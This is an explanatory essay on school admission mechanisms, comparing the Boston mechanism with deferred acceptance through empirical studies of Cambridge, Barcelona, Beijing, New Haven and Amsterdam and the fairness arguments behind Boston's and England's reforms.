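The average estimated chances for each kind of student differ sharply between schools. Graham & Parks was the most popular school, while King Open usually had room for everyone.

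| | Paid lunch: listed first | Paid lunch: listed second | Subsidised lunch: listed first | Subsidised lunch: listed second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham & Parks | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Haggerty | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| King Open | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The chances of getting into a second choice apply to students who missed their first. Subsidised-lunch families therefore had much less reason to strategise than paid-lunch families, which may be why they hardly responded to the loss of proximity priority at the competitive schools.

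### What pins down the preferences

A single list only shows that a family's values lie in some region. To learn how values are distributed across families, the economist has to see similar families facing different choices. Agarwal and Somaini prove that two kinds of variation can provide these comparisons.

One source of information is a change in admission chances. Suppose A adds a classroom, which raises a first-choice applicant's chance there from 0.2 to 0.3, while the chance at B stays at 0.9. A sophisticated family now lists B first only if it values B at more than 1/3 of A, up from 2/9. The families that switch to A are those that value B at between 2/9 and 1/3 of A, and the share listing A first rises by their share of the population. With enough such changes, we could estimate the whole distribution of these relative values. Cambridge had only a few years of data and a few types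 of priority, so changes in admission chances alone would leave much of the distribution unknown.

The other is distance. Agarwal and Somaini measure the value of a school in miles of travel, so each extra mile lowers it by exactly one. Comparing how many otherwise similar families list B first at different distances shows how strongly they like it before travel is counted. This works only if the distance to a school is unrelated to unobserved tastes for it. If families who love a school move closer to it, some of their enthusiasm is counted as a dislike of travel. Che and colleagues cite a study of New York in which ignoring such moves overstated families' dislike of commuting by 15 percent.

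### The estimation procedure

Agarwal and Somaini then assume that values are normally distributed around averages that depend on the school, the family's lunch status, ethnicity and home language, and whether the child has priority at the school. The probability that a family with given characteristics submits a given list has no simple formula, so they use a Gibbs sampler, which repeatedly draws possible values for every family.

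The sampler starts by giving each family values that would make its actual list the best one. It then repeatedly re-estimates the average values, re-estimates how much families vary around them, and draws new values for each family, one school at a time, within the limits that keep its list optimal. For a sophisticated family that listed B first in the two-school example, the new value of B comes from a normal distribution restricted to values above 2/9 of the family's current value for A. After many cycles, averaging the draws gives nearly the same answer as maximum likelihood, the usual method of finding the preferences that make the observed lists most probable.

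Under the baseline assumptions, 97.3 percent of students submitted a list that would have been optimal for some set of values. Agarwal and Somaini prove that some set of values can justify almost any list, except where a family wastes a choice on a school it has no chance of getting into. The high percentage is therefore not evidence that nearly everyone was sophisticated. Most of the remaining students listed Graham & Parks second, which is the same kind of mistake that shows up in the Boston records.

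### Stated and true first choices

Assuming that families optimise, 83.4 percent of students got the school they listed first, but only 72.3 percent got their true first choice.

| | All students | Paid lunch | Subsidised lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the school listed first | 83.4% | 79.4% | 91.9% |
| Got the true first choice | 72.3% | 64.6% | 88.8% |

Much of the gap comes from Graham & Parks. By these estimates, it was the favourite of 33 percent of paid-lunch students, but only 20 percent listed it first. Taking the lists at face value implies that paid-lunch families valued it at 1.29 miles more than the average school. Allowing for strategy raises this to 1.93 miles. For subsidised-lunch families, it lowers the estimate from 0.40 miles above the average school to 0.20 below it. They could easily have got in, so their failure to apply suggests that they didn't much want to.

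### How the verdict changes with the assumption

Agarwal and Somaini used the estimates to simulate the same families under deferred acceptance. They did this for the baseline, for a version in which everyone lists truthfully, and for two versions in which families optimise with mistaken beliefs. In one, families base their beliefs on the previous year's applications. In the other, they know how competitive each school is overall but ignore their own priority and lunch status. The table gives the average student's gain from the Boston mechanism over deferred acceptance, in miles of travel.

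| Assumption about families | All students | Paid lunch | Subsidised lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise with correct beliefs | 0.078 | 0.107 | 0.021 |
| Optimise, ignoring their own priority | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.001 |
| Optimise on last year's chances | 0.032 | 0.069 | −0.033 |
| List truthfully | −0.065 | −0.102 | 0.008 |

The baseline gain from the Boston mechanism over deferred acceptance is about 125 metres, for students who travel about a mile to school. The gain falls by more than half when students have mistaken beliefs, and the estimate based on last year's admission chances is small enough that it could be zero. If everyone reports truthfully, the average student prefers deferred acceptance.

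The sign changes mainly because the two assumptions lead to different interpretations of second and third choices. Many paid-lunch families used those choices on popular schools where they had little or no chance, even though they could have listed a safe school. If they were truthful, they liked the popular schools better, but may have liked the safe one well enough too. If they were optimising, they preferred being left without a seat to taking the safe school. So under the truthful assumption, about half of students prefer at least five schools to being unassigned, while under the optimising assumption, about half prefer at most two.

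Deferred acceptance is better at giving students their third, fourth or fifth choice when they miss their higher choices. That helps if families want those schools, but matters little if they would rather go unassigned and look for a place elsewhere. The second case could be true in Cambridge, where the city later found places for 92 percent of the students the mechanism left unassigned, though mostly at schools they had not listed. Charter and private schools were also available.

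Even if everyone is truthful, more students expect to do better under the Boston mechanism (41.5 percent) than under deferred acceptance (26.1 percent). Deferred acceptance is better on average only because the students who benefit from it gain more.

The baseline estimate of 0.078 has a standard error of only 0.009, but changing the assumption about behaviour moves the estimate by 0.14 miles, far more than sampling error could. We can't tell from the lists alone which assumption is right. The boundary test makes it hard to believe that everyone is truthful, so the last row is probably wrong for Cambridge as a whole, but the test gives no reason to think that everyone optimises with correct beliefs. We can be confident only that the average effect on assignments is small. None of the figures includes the time families spend finding out which schools are safe, and including it would weigh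 against the Boston mechanism.

### Naive and sophisticated families in one model

Agarwal and Somaini also estimated a version with Pathak and Sönmez's two types, naive and sophisticated, in which sophisticated families know their true chances of admission. To separate the types, they assumed that both have the same distribution of preferences. They estimated that 38 percent of paid-lunch students and 32 percent of subsidised-lunch students were naive.

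| | Naive, Boston mechanism | Sophisticated, Boston mechanism | Either type, deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got true first choice | 78.4% | 76.2% | 70.0% |
| Got true second choice | 6.5% | 12.3% | 13.1% |
| Average gain over deferred acceptance | 0.024 miles | 0.094 miles | – |

The average naive student is slightly better off than under deferred acceptance (N − D = 0.024), but gains only about a quarter as much as the average sophisticated student (S − D = 0.094). The relative gain from sophistication, S − N, is 0.070.

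Both older theories help explain this. About a third of the sophisticated students whose favourite is Graham & Parks avoid listing it first, which gives naive students who want it a better chance, as Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda described. But naive students lose priority at their second and third choices, as Pathak and Sönmez predicted. About 17 percent of naive paid-lunch students are unassigned, compared with about 6 percent of sophisticated ones. 8.3 percent of naive paid-lunch students have justified envy, three times the share among sophisticated ones.

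The model makes S larger than N by construction, though, as the 2011 lottery model did, because nobody knows who is naive. The Cambridge estimates therefore can't test the claim by Babaioff and colleagues that naivety can be an advantage.

The estimated share of naive families depends heavily on the assumptions too. Families may fall somewhere between the two types, and sophisticated families may want different schools from naive ones, for instance because both sophistication and tastes are related to education. In a similar model for Barcelona, the estimated strategic share was above 94 percent. Agarwal and Somaini suggest that the results for Barcelona and Cambridge may differ because 93 percent of students in Barcelona got the school they listed first, compared with 84 percent in Cambridge.

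### Bounds instead of exact estimates

Some economists have tried to assume less and accept a less exact answer. This is called partial identification, because the data narrow a quantity to a range of values instead of a single one. Hwang (2015), in *A Robust Redesign of High School Match*, used two weak assumptions. The first is that students know which of any two schools is harder for them to get into, though they may be wrong about their chances. The second is that they list a school only if they prefer it to the schools that are easier to get into. Che and colleagues state the second assumption as never ranking a harder school above an easier one unless one prefers it.

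In the two-school example, A is the harder school to get into. A family that lists A first must prefer A, whether the family is naive or sophisticated. A family that lists B first may prefer either school, so we cannot tell from its list which one it prefers. If 30 percent list A first, the share who prefer A is between 30 and 100 percent, a range that includes every row of the first table.

That range is too wide to be useful alone. But families differ in their admission priorities, so B may be harder to get into for some, and those who list it first must prefer it. If their tastes are otherwise comparable to other families', their choices limit the range from the other side. Hwang combines many such conditions into inequalities that the average preferences must satisfy, and reports the set of preferences consistent with all of them.

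This approach gave ranges narrow enough to be informative when applied to high school admissions in Seoul. In Hwang's simulations, the Boston mechanism was more efficient than deferred acceptance, but it penalised students who naively reported their true preferences. The average efficiency result agrees with the one from Cambridge, which is reassuring because Hwang does not assume that families know their chances or optimise.

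Yinghua He's study of Beijing makes an even weaker assumption, that parents only avoid strategies that can never be the best choice, such as listing an unacceptable school first. Che and colleagues report that this assumption fits the Beijing lists substantially better than assuming that all parents optimise.

### Measuring what a school does for its students

Strategic lists also make it harder to estimate whether getting into a particular school helps a student later on. A common approach compares students just above a school's admission cutoff with those just below it, since the two groups are otherwise almost alike. But those just below the cutoff go to many different places. To measure the effect of school j compared with school k, economists need to identify the students near the cutoff who would truly choose j first and k next among the schools open to them, which may not be possible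 from strategic lists.

Bertanha, Luflade and Mourifié (2023), in *Causal Effects in Matching Mechanisms with Strategically Reported Preferences*, handle strategic lists in two steps. They first find every pair of first and next-best options that each student could have, given her list. Then they take all the students near the cutoff who could have the pair (j, k), and calculate how far those who actually have a different pair could distort the group's average.

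Suppose half of this group graduate, and at least 80 percent of the group truly have the preference in question. The graduation rate among the students of interest is lowest if all of the other 20 percent graduate, at (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8, or 37.5 percent. It is highest if none of them do, at 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent. Better information about preferences tightens these bounds. If at least 95 percent have the preference, the range shrinks to about 47 to 53 percent.

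They applied the method to university admissions in Chile, where 88,000 students in 2010 could list at most eight of 1,092 programmes. Chile uses deferred acceptance, but the limit on the length of lists gives students a reason to leave out programmes they are unlikely to get into. Under the weakest assumption, that students list some of the programmes they like in the right order, the bounds were mostly too wide to be informative. Under a stronger one, that a student who lists fewer than eight has revealed her true preferences, the bounds were generally narrow and sometimes gave a single number.

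The results also gave evidence against treating the lists as truthful. If every student were truthful, the stronger assumption would hold too, so estimates based on truthfulness should fall within the bounds it implies. Many fell outside, even though 80 percent of the students had listed fewer than eight programmes. A student who leaves many slots empty may therefore still have left out programmes she wanted.

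The first step can be adapted to the Boston mechanism, for example by using Agarwal and Somaini's approach to narrow down preferences. But the second step would need care because it assumes that every student ends up at the best school open to her, which may not be true of a naive student under the Boston mechanism.

### When the rank itself matters

All of these methods assume that a family cares which school it gets, not where it ranked that school. In *Rankings-Dependent Preferences*, Kloosterman and Troyan (2024) report that officials in Cambridge doubted this. The officials told them that they understood the economists' case against the Boston mechanism, but that parents don't like getting a school they ranked low.

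Kloosterman and Troyan model this by adding a term to the value of a school x:

u(x) = v(x) + ρ(rank of x on the list),

where ρ is larger for higher ranks. If this is right, listing schools in order of v is no longer always best, even under deferred acceptance. Moving a less popular school to the top makes it more likely that the family gets a "first choice". It also makes lists harder to interpret. In the two-school example, suppose that getting the school listed first adds a bonus of 1. A sophisticated family that values A at 10 would then list B first if B is worth more than 1.4, where without the bonus B would have to be worth more than 2.2.

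To see whether such a bonus exists, they ran an experiment with real goods. Subjects first stated what 20 goods were worth to them. Then they ranked five of these, including a backpack, a water bottle and a pack of pens, and received one through either the Boston mechanism or a random serial dictatorship. Random serial dictatorship is deferred acceptance with the same random priority order for every good, and is strategy-proof if people have ordinary preferences. Afterwards, subjects again stated the value of the good they had received, so the change in value measures ρ.

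Under the serial dictatorship, the value of a good rose by $2.87 on average if the subject had ranked it first and fell by $0.69 if she had ranked it last. Under the Boston mechanism, the value of a first choice rose by only about $0.60, and the raw averages did not clearly decline with rank, though rank mattered under both mechanisms in a regression. The two mechanisms did not differ in how often subjects ranked truthfully or in how well off they ended up. The authors call the evidence mixed.

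Even a modest effect of this kind could matter in Cambridge because the estimated difference between the mechanisms is small. In the baseline, 83.4 percent of students get the school they list first under the Boston mechanism, compared with 67.8 percent under deferred acceptance. If getting the school they list first were worth an extra half mile of travel to students, and nobody changed their list because of it, the Boston mechanism's average advantage would rise from 0.08 to about 0.16 miles.

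## Measured gains and losses in four cities

In Cambridge, whether families were estimated to gain or lose from the Boston mechanism depended on what researchers assumed they knew about their chances. Economists have since made similar estimates for Barcelona, Beijing, New Haven and Amsterdam, with different assumptions about that knowledge. The Barcelona estimates favour the Boston mechanism, and those for New Haven and Amsterdam favour deferred acceptance. In Beijing, whether naive families do better under the Boston mechanism depends on how the other parents behave.

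### If families know their chances

Barcelona uses a version of the Boston mechanism to place three-year-olds, who can then stay at the same school for primary education. *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices* (Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell, 2020) uses the lists of 6,836 families from 2006. Each family could rank up to ten of 317 schools. A family gets 40 priority points at a school where the child has a sibling and 30 at a school in its zone. Under a rule peculiar to Spain, the points a family has at its first choice also count at every other school on its list, so its first choice matters a good deal for its chances at the others.

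Ninety-three percent of children got the school their family listed first, even though there was competition for places. After round 1, 44 percent of the schools were full, and most of those still open to a rejected child never filled. Families seem to have taken this into account when they made their lists. Forty-one percent could have listed first a school that was closer, cheaper and had better test scores than the one they chose, but only 14 percent of those better schools would have been easier for the family to get into.

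Calsamiglia and colleagues divide families into Pathak and Sönmez's two types and assume that the sophisticated ones know their true chances of admission. The share of each type may vary with education, family circumstances and school zone, but not with where in the zone a family lives. This restriction lets the researchers tell the types apart by how distance affects applications to a good school just outside the zone. Naive families apply more often the closer they live, while sophisticated families respond much less to distance because they know their chances are poor at any distance.

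Ten choices from 317 schools give more than 10²⁴ possible lists, far too many to compare, so the study works backwards from the last choice. A tenth choice matters only if the first nine schools have rejected the child. The study finds the best tenth choice for that case, then the best ninth choice given the tenth, and so on up the list. A family can learn from earlier rejections only that its lottery number is below some level, which keeps the problem small.

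An estimated 96 percent of families were sophisticated, ranging from 95 percent of parents who had not finished high school to 98 percent of those educated beyond it. The model fitted the lists significantly worse with the share fixed at 80 percent. The naive share is much lower than the Boston records suggested, partly because of how the model treats fallbacks. A family that gambles on two popular schools looks naive in the Boston records, but it may be content with a leftover school or with leaving the public system.

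A change in school zones made it possible to check the model. The city announced the new zones on 27 March 2007, and families had to submit their lists by 20 April. In 2006, 24 percent of families had put first on their list a school that was in their zone on the old map but not on the new one. In 2007, 12 percent did. The model, estimated on the 2006 lists alone, predicted a fall to 15 percent. This is good evidence that families respond to priorities. It is weaker evidence that they know their exact chances, since anyone who roughly understood that living in the zone helps would have reacted the same way.

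In a simulated switch to deferred acceptance, with every family ranking schools truthfully, the average family would lose 5.4 utils, the model's unit of value, or an estimated €1,020. This is small for a family that cares about distance, which would lose about 55 utils by having to travel more than 500 metres. A third of families would lose from the change, 12 percent would gain and the rest would be almost unaffected.

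Sophisticated families would lose 5.3 utils on average and naive ones 5.7, so both types gain in absolute terms from the Boston mechanism. The paper also puts the naive families' loss at €1,970, but it prints the same figure for their gain under another mechanism, where the gain in utils is quite different, so the euro figure is probably a misprint. The larger average loss for naive families doesn't mean that naivety helps, because the two averages describe different households and the gap of 0.4 utils is tiny compared with the standard deviation of 31 utils in individual families' changes. Any one family in the model does at least as well by strategising, because it takes its chances of admission as given. Babaioff and colleagues describe the Barcelona results as similar to those from Cambridge, where sophisticated families gained more than naive ones, but the estimates in utils do not show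 that pattern.

Much of the loss comes from the zones. Under deferred acceptance, a family can try for a school elsewhere without risking its priority at home, so residents keep the seats at good local schools. Seventy percent of children end up in their own zone under deferred acceptance, against 65 percent under the Boston mechanism. Among children whose favourite school is outside their zone, 42 percent get it under deferred acceptance, 47 percent under the Boston mechanism, and 59 percent under top trading cycles, a strategy-proof mechanism in which students in effect trade their priorities. Top trading cycles also beats the Boston mechanism by 1.9 utils on average. The Barcelona study is therefore at least as strong an argument against enforcing zone priorities as it is for the Boston mechanism.

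### If parents play too safe

In *Gaming the Boston School Choice Mechanism in Beijing*, Yinghua He studied a neighbourhood where schools had no priorities. In 1999, 914 pupils could apply for 960 seats at four middle schools, and a single lottery broke every tie. The best school had 63 seats and the second best had 227. In a later survey, 83 percent of the parents who answered named the first of these as the best, but only 228 applicants had listed it first, while 431 had listed the second best first. Applicants who listed the best school first had a 27 percent chance of a seat there, compared with 51 percent for those who listed the second best first. Neither school had any seats left in round 2.

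He assumes only that parents avoid lists that could never be their best choice, so he can estimate preferences without deciding who is naive, but he has no estimate of the share of each type. He can still compare what parents did with what would have been best for them. About 22 percent submitted a full list headed by the best school, but 34 percent would have done so if every parent had played a best response to the others' submitted lists. For the second school the figures were 43 and 30 percent. Parents were overcautious, and so many chose the safer school that it was no longer a very safe choice.

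Richer and better-educated parents were no better at finding the best list, but they had better alternatives, so a truthful list was more often their best choice. A child could get into a good school outside the mechanism through a parent's job there, a prize, an exam or a payment. In 2002 the best school admitted 147 pupils in these ways, more than twice the number of seats it had offered through the mechanism.

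To measure gains, He placed each parent in the Boston mechanism twice for each of two sets of rivals, once as a naive applicant and once as a sophisticated one, and compared the results with those under deferred acceptance.

When rivals behave as the real parents did, both types prefer the Boston mechanism on average. Naive parents gain an average of 0.22 units of utility, equivalent to an 8 percent change in the distance to school, and sophisticated parents gain 0.99, equivalent to 40 percent. A switch to deferred acceptance would make 55 percent of naive parents worse off and 27 percent better off. Naive parents benefit from the Boston mechanism because overcautious parents leave the best school to those who list it first. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda described this effect for rivals who strategise well, but here the rivals avoid the school more than they should.

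The second set of rivals consists only of naive parents and parents who play best responses. As long as fewer than 80 percent are naive, naive parents lose 0.46 on average from the Boston mechanism and sophisticated ones gain about 0.1. With a naive share of x, deferred acceptance is better for the average parent if

0.46x > 0.1(1 − x),

which holds once x is above about 18 percent. He's simulations agree, with deferred acceptance ahead when between 20 and 70 percent of parents are naive. If 80 percent or more are naive, both types do better under the Boston mechanism.

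The relative gain from sophistication, S − N, is 0.77 against the real parents and 0.56 against the simulated ones. In the 2017 version, the gain that Babaioff and colleagues attributed to naive families in Beijing is therefore absolute. He's method could not have found a relative gain for naive families, because each parent faces the same rivals in both roles, so the best list can never do worse than the truthful one. He suggests that a naive parent in Beijing might deter others from the small best school, which is the commitment argument, but the rivals in his simulations cannot react to her.

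### If researchers ask the families

Economists studying Barcelona and Beijing had only applicants' lists to work from, apart from some survey answers that He did not use in his estimates. For *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2021) interviewed 417 families at home in New Haven, Connecticut, whose children were about to start high school, and asked which schools they wanted and what they thought their chances of admission were. About three-quarters of the families had applied through the city's school choice system, which let them list up to four of 12 schools. In 2015 the city used a close variant of the Boston mechanism that put sibling priority ahead of rank, and in 2017 it used the Boston mechanism itself. Few applicants had siblings at the schools they wanted, so the change of rule would have altered only about 1 percent of placements.

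Each family estimated its chances of admission to the first and second schools on two imaginary lists. The average error was 37 percentage points, and the estimates were 8 points too high on average. A third of the true chances were 10 percent or lower, but only 15 percent of the estimates were that low. Families also underestimated how much ranking a school lower reduces the chance of admission. In survey answers from Beijing parents, He found the same error. Parents who had ranked the second-best school second rated their chances of getting in at about 5 out of 10, although it had no seats left for them.

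Thirty-two percent of the New Haven applicants put a school other than their stated favourite first. In nearly half of these cases, that school was harder to get into than the favourite, so listing the favourite first would have given them a better chance at a school they liked more. These families fit neither of the theorists' types, because they strategised but did worse than naive applicants would have.

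Some of the apparent strategising may be faulty memory. The interviews took place after families had learned their placements, and only 72 percent of applicants correctly named the school they had listed first. Kapor and colleagues allow for these errors in their model, and their welfare results hold when they leave out the families who misremembered. Families' stated beliefs about their chances also predict how they applied. Among families with the same true chances of admission, those in the most optimistic quarter were 17 percentage points more likely to list their favourite first than those in the least optimistic quarter. After accounting for beliefs, the true chances had no additional predictive power.

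Kapor and colleagues assume that every family maximises its expected utility given its beliefs. A family's belief about its standing at a school is the truth plus an error, which can depend on its priority, where it ranks the school, its general optimism and the particular school. They do not divide families into types. On these assumptions, switching to deferred acceptance would benefit the average family as much as cutting 3.9 miles from each trip, or 27 percent of what it gains from choosing a school instead of taking the neighbourhood one. The result holds under many kinds of untruthful ranking in deferred acceptance.

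They then repeated the estimate as most economists would have made it, ignoring the survey and assuming that families knew their chances. The Boston mechanism now came out ahead by 1.8 miles, a change of 5.7 miles from the first estimate. In another simulation, the city kept its mechanism but every family had correct beliefs. The average family gained 4.5 miles, about half a mile more than it would gain from deferred acceptance. Families' mistakes therefore account for about 4.5 miles of the difference between the two estimates. The remaining mile or so arises because an economist who treats mistaken lists as careful choices also gets families' preferences wrong.

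In Amsterdam, *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice* (2015), by Monique de Haan, Pieter Gautier, Hessel Oosterbeek and Bas van der Klaauw, combines real applications under the Boston mechanism with a survey in which students gave each school points, starting from 100 for their favourite. The points measure strength of preference directly, without inferring it from lists that may be strategic. Babaioff and colleagues report its finding that students had higher expected utility under deferred acceptance. Kapor and colleagues point out that the survey did not ask about beliefs, so it cannot separate students who misjudged their chances from those who took a reasonable risk and lost. Students also had nothing at stake when they gave points, and averaging the points assumes that 50 means the same to one student as to another.

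### Absolute and relative gains side by side

In this table a positive number favours the Boston mechanism, except in the last column, where it favours sophistication.

| | Naive share | S − D, sophisticated | N − D, naive | All families | S − N, relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 4% | 5.3 utils | 5.7 utils | 5.4 utils | Not reported |
| Beijing, rivals as observed | Not estimated | 0.99 | 0.22 | Not reported | 0.77 |
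| Beijing, two types, under 80% naive | Set by He | 0.1 | −0.46 | Depends on the share | 0.56 |
| New Haven, beliefs as surveyed | No types | – | – | −3.9 miles | – |
| New Haven, correct beliefs | None | 0.55 miles | – | 0.55 miles | – |
| Amsterdam | No types | – | – | Negative | – |

The last column shows S − N, the gain to one family if it alone learns the correct beliefs. It excludes the 4.5 miles that New Haven families would gain from correct beliefs, because that figure is the gain when all families learn at once and competition changes as a result.

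Sophisticated families, those who know their admission chances and use them well, do better under the Boston mechanism in every city with an estimate, including Cambridge. The estimates conflict only for other families.

The gains and losses are hard to compare across cities. A util in Barcelona is roughly the disutility of walking another 100 metres. New Haven's 3.9 miles is about fifty times the gain in Cambridge, but part of that difference may reflect how little New Haven families mind travelling. If 3.9 miles is 27 percent of the average benefit of choosing a school, the whole benefit is worth more than 14 miles per trip, so the figure mostly reflects families' willingness to travel a long way to avoid the neighbourhood school.

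### Differences between the cities

Priorities explain part of the Barcelona result, since deferred acceptance protects families who live near good schools, but they don't explain why Beijing and New Haven had opposite results. Beijing had no priorities, and in New Haven only 8 percent of applicants had a sibling at any school they listed. These are close to the conditions under which Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda expected the Boston mechanism to do well. In New Haven, it would do slightly better than deferred acceptance if families knew their chances of admission.

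The cities also differ in competition and fallbacks. In New Haven 61 percent of applicants got their first choice and 26 percent got no place through the main lottery. They could still attend a neighbourhood school, but most had applied because they wanted something else. A wrong belief does more harm there than in Barcelona, where nearly everyone got their first choice. In Beijing a fifth of the families skipped the mechanism, and about a third of those had a child at the best school three years later, so a bold list carries little risk for families like these.

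Experience with a mechanism seems to matter less than one might expect. Calsamiglia and colleagues justify their assumption that sophisticated families are fully rational partly by noting that Barcelona had used its mechanism for more than 20 years. But New Haven had run centralised school choice since at least 1997 and published the numbers of seats and of the previous year's applicants, and families who used this information made errors as large as those of families who did not.

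### Differences between the assumptions

In New Haven, the estimated result changed sign when researchers used a survey of families' beliefs instead of assuming that families know their admission chances. Calsamiglia and colleagues make that assumption for 96 percent of Barcelona's families, so their result has the same weakness. The zone reform offers some reassurance, because Barcelona families responded sensibly when their chances changed. But a survey of beliefs would be needed to show whether they respond well enough for the Boston mechanism to do better.

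Mistakes do not always favour deferred acceptance. In Beijing, naive applicants do better under the Boston mechanism because of parents' mistakes. Kapor and colleagues measure the welfare of the families who made the mistakes, while the Beijing study, by He, measures the welfare of a naive or a sophisticated parent surrounded by people who make them. The Beijing study leaves out how the overcautious parents fared. A seat that one family gives up by misjudging its chances goes to another, so both findings could hold in the same city.

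He argues that the naive parent's welfare is probably a reasonable lower bound for everyone, because a parent who can't work out the best list can always rank schools in their true order of preference. In New Haven, about one application in six came from a family that tried to strategize but chose a school that it liked less and that was harder to get into. If Beijing had many such parents, the lower bound fails, and the average parent there may have gained less from the Boston mechanism than the figures for the two types suggest.

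Estimated gains and losses depend heavily on the statistical model, even when the data are the same. The 2012 version of *Gaming the Boston School Choice Mechanism in Beijing* used the same 914 pupils but estimated their preferences with a different method.

| Effect of switching to deferred acceptance, in distance to school | 2012 version | 2017 version |
|---|---|---|
| Naive parent, rivals as observed | Loss, distance triples | Loss, 8% farther |
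| Naive parent, two types only | Gain, 7% closer | Gain, 17% closer (under 80% naive) |
| Sophisticated parent, two types only | Loss, 91% farther | Loss, 3% farther (under 80% naive) |

The gains and losses go in the same directions in both versions, but one of the losses is about a thirtieth as large in the later one. Given the studies' assumptions, it is reasonable to trust them on who gains relative to whom, but to be much more cautious about the size of the gains.

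None of the four estimates subtracts the effort of strategising. Yinghua He cites an experiment he ran with Yan Chen, in which the cost of finding out what others wanted reduced the potential gain from the Boston mechanism and sometimes eliminated it.

The studies also differ on which families a switch to deferred acceptance would hurt. In Barcelona, 37 percent of parents without a high school education would lose and 8 percent would gain, compared with 28 and 13 percent of the most educated parents. The families who would gain live in zones with slightly better schools. In Beijing, too, well-off families are less likely to lose, mainly because they have other ways into a good school. In New Haven, poorer families gain the most.

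## Whether fairness to naive applicants justifies replacing the mechanism

Boston replaced its mechanism years before economists had estimated who gained from it in any city, and fairness to naive parents was one of the main reasons. In October 2003, after a *Boston Globe* story on the mechanism's flaws, the district's planning staff met the economist Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, who proposed two strategy-proof replacements, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. The district's 2004 guide still told parents to strategise, advising those who wanted a better chance of a "first choice" to "consider choosing less popular schools".

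In May 2005 the superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended deferred acceptance to Boston's School Committee. He wrote that a strategy-proof system "levels the playing field" because it reduces the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. The district also acknowledged that the need to strategise "provides an advantage to families who have the time, resources and knowledge" to do the research. The Committee voted unanimously for the change on 20 July 2005. A task force of community members had preferred top trading cycles, but Payzant thought it harder to explain and doubted that families should be able to trade sibling priority.

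According to Pathak and Sönmez, the leader of the West Zone Parents Group, which taught its members how to rank schools, wanted the district to keep the mechanism and help parents make better choices. At a hearing in 2004, another opponent of the change objected to officials treating strategising as "a dirty word". By Proposition 3, strategic parents do at least as well in the Boston mechanism's best equilibrium as under deferred acceptance, so they had a selfish reason to object. But they may also have believed that the old mechanism gave families a useful way to show what mattered to them.

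Others had the opposite complaint. The parent of four who had never listed the Timilty school told the Committee in June 2005 that he and his wife took dozens of calls from other parents each year and had to tell them "don't make your first choice your first choice". He said this advice made parents angry, and that those who never heard it were hurt more.

### England's ban and the districts that still use the mechanism

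Many schools in England used a rule known as "first preference first", under which they offered places to children who had ranked them first and only then considered anyone else. *First choice ruling to be axed* (Tes, July 2005) reports that the officials who judge admissions disputes had ordered schools in Kent and Calderdale to drop the rule. Six selective schools in Kent used it, while those in neighbouring Bromley went by exam results alone. A family could try for Bromley and risk ending up at a non-selective school, or give up Bromley for a better chance at a selective school in Kent. The officials objected that the rule forced parents into tactical choices. This complaint is broader than Payzant's because it also applies to parents who understand the rule.

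*The Schools Admissions Code* (2006) listed "first preference first" as an unfair criterion, along with parents' occupation and marital status. It made an exception for areas without selective schools where every school agreed to use the rule. The ban took effect in 2007, and many local authorities moved to deferred acceptance. The Tes article *New rules lead to scramble on admissions* pointed out that the Code's wording covered "maintained schools" and so appeared to leave out academies, which are state-funded but independent of local authorities.

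Elsewhere, the mechanism is still in use, but published lists of its users go out of date quickly. In 2009 Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda reported that Seattle, which had given it up ten years earlier, had gone back to a version of it. They also listed Denver, which adopted a new mechanism in 2012, according to a timeline Pathak presented at the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research. In 2018 Dur and colleagues named Minneapolis, Seattle, San Diego, Lee County and, in Germany, Freiburg and North Rhine-Westphalia as users of the Boston mechanism or a close variant. Amsterdam had stopped using it in 2014 and Wake County, North Carolina, in 2015. Some of the places on the 2018 list may have changed mechanisms since.

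### The argument in four steps

The fairness argument for replacing the mechanism has three premises about skill and a fourth about costs.

1. A family's skill at ranking schools should not decide where its child goes to school.
2. Under the Boston mechanism, that skill does help decide it.
3. Under deferred acceptance, it does not.
4. A district that changes to deferred acceptance loses nothing more valuable than what it gains.

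### Whether skill should count

Much of the effort that the Boston mechanism rewards goes into learning about other families. This weakens one possible reply to the first premise, which is that parents who do their homework deserve some return for it. On the West Zone Parents Group's email list, parents tried to work out how many siblings would enter the Philbrick school that year and who planned to list it first. Knowing this helps a family get a seat, but it doesn't help them judge whether the school suits their child. In his plan for the new system, Payzant told families to visit schools and talk to principals and teachers instead. Children can also end up at the wrong school because of a bad list that their parents wrote.

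The premise is convincing, but it supports only the limited conclusion that replacing the mechanism would remove one unfair influence on admissions. Even if strategic skill no longer mattered, addresses, siblings and lotteries would still decide who gets in, and families with money could still gain an advantage by moving closer to a good school.

### Whether the Boston mechanism rewards skill

The second premise can mean two things. The first is that a strategist does better than a naive applicant who wants the same schools, so S is greater than N. The evidence for this is strong. It holds in every city with an estimate, although the models used there largely assume it. Babaioff and colleagues found exceptions, but these require rivals to know who is naive.

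In his memo, Payzant claimed instead that the mechanism harms naive parents, which would mean that N is less than D. The evidence for this is mixed. Naive families gained slightly from the Boston mechanism in Cambridge, and in Beijing they gained or lost depending on how other parents behaved.

These two readings can lead to different decisions. In the six-student lottery example, switching to deferred acceptance makes everyone equal, but only one naive student gains, and only slightly, while the other five students, including two naive ones, end up worse off. People who object to the gap itself will still see this as an improvement, but those who care about how naive families fare should want evidence that these families would gain. The Boston records could not provide that evidence because they did not contain true preferences.

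### Whether deferred acceptance removes the advantage

Under deferred acceptance no family can gain from submitting an untrue list, but some do so anyway. Basteck and Mantovani cite several studies of real admissions and laboratory markets in which applicants misreported their preferences under strategy-proof mechanisms, and in which harmful mistakes were more common among people with lower cognitive ability, less education or lower social status. Skill therefore still matters after the mechanism is changed.

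Limits on list length can also make strategy matter again. If each family could list only one school, the two mechanisms would be identical, because each child would apply once and every school would take its highest-priority applicants. With longer lists, families still have to decide which schools to include. Naghizadeh and Wang (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Information*, note that Washington, DC, allows 12 schools and Chicago 20. New York City also had a limit of 12 until recently. Naghizadeh and Wang add that even with no limit, nobody can research hundreds of schools, so families must leave some out.

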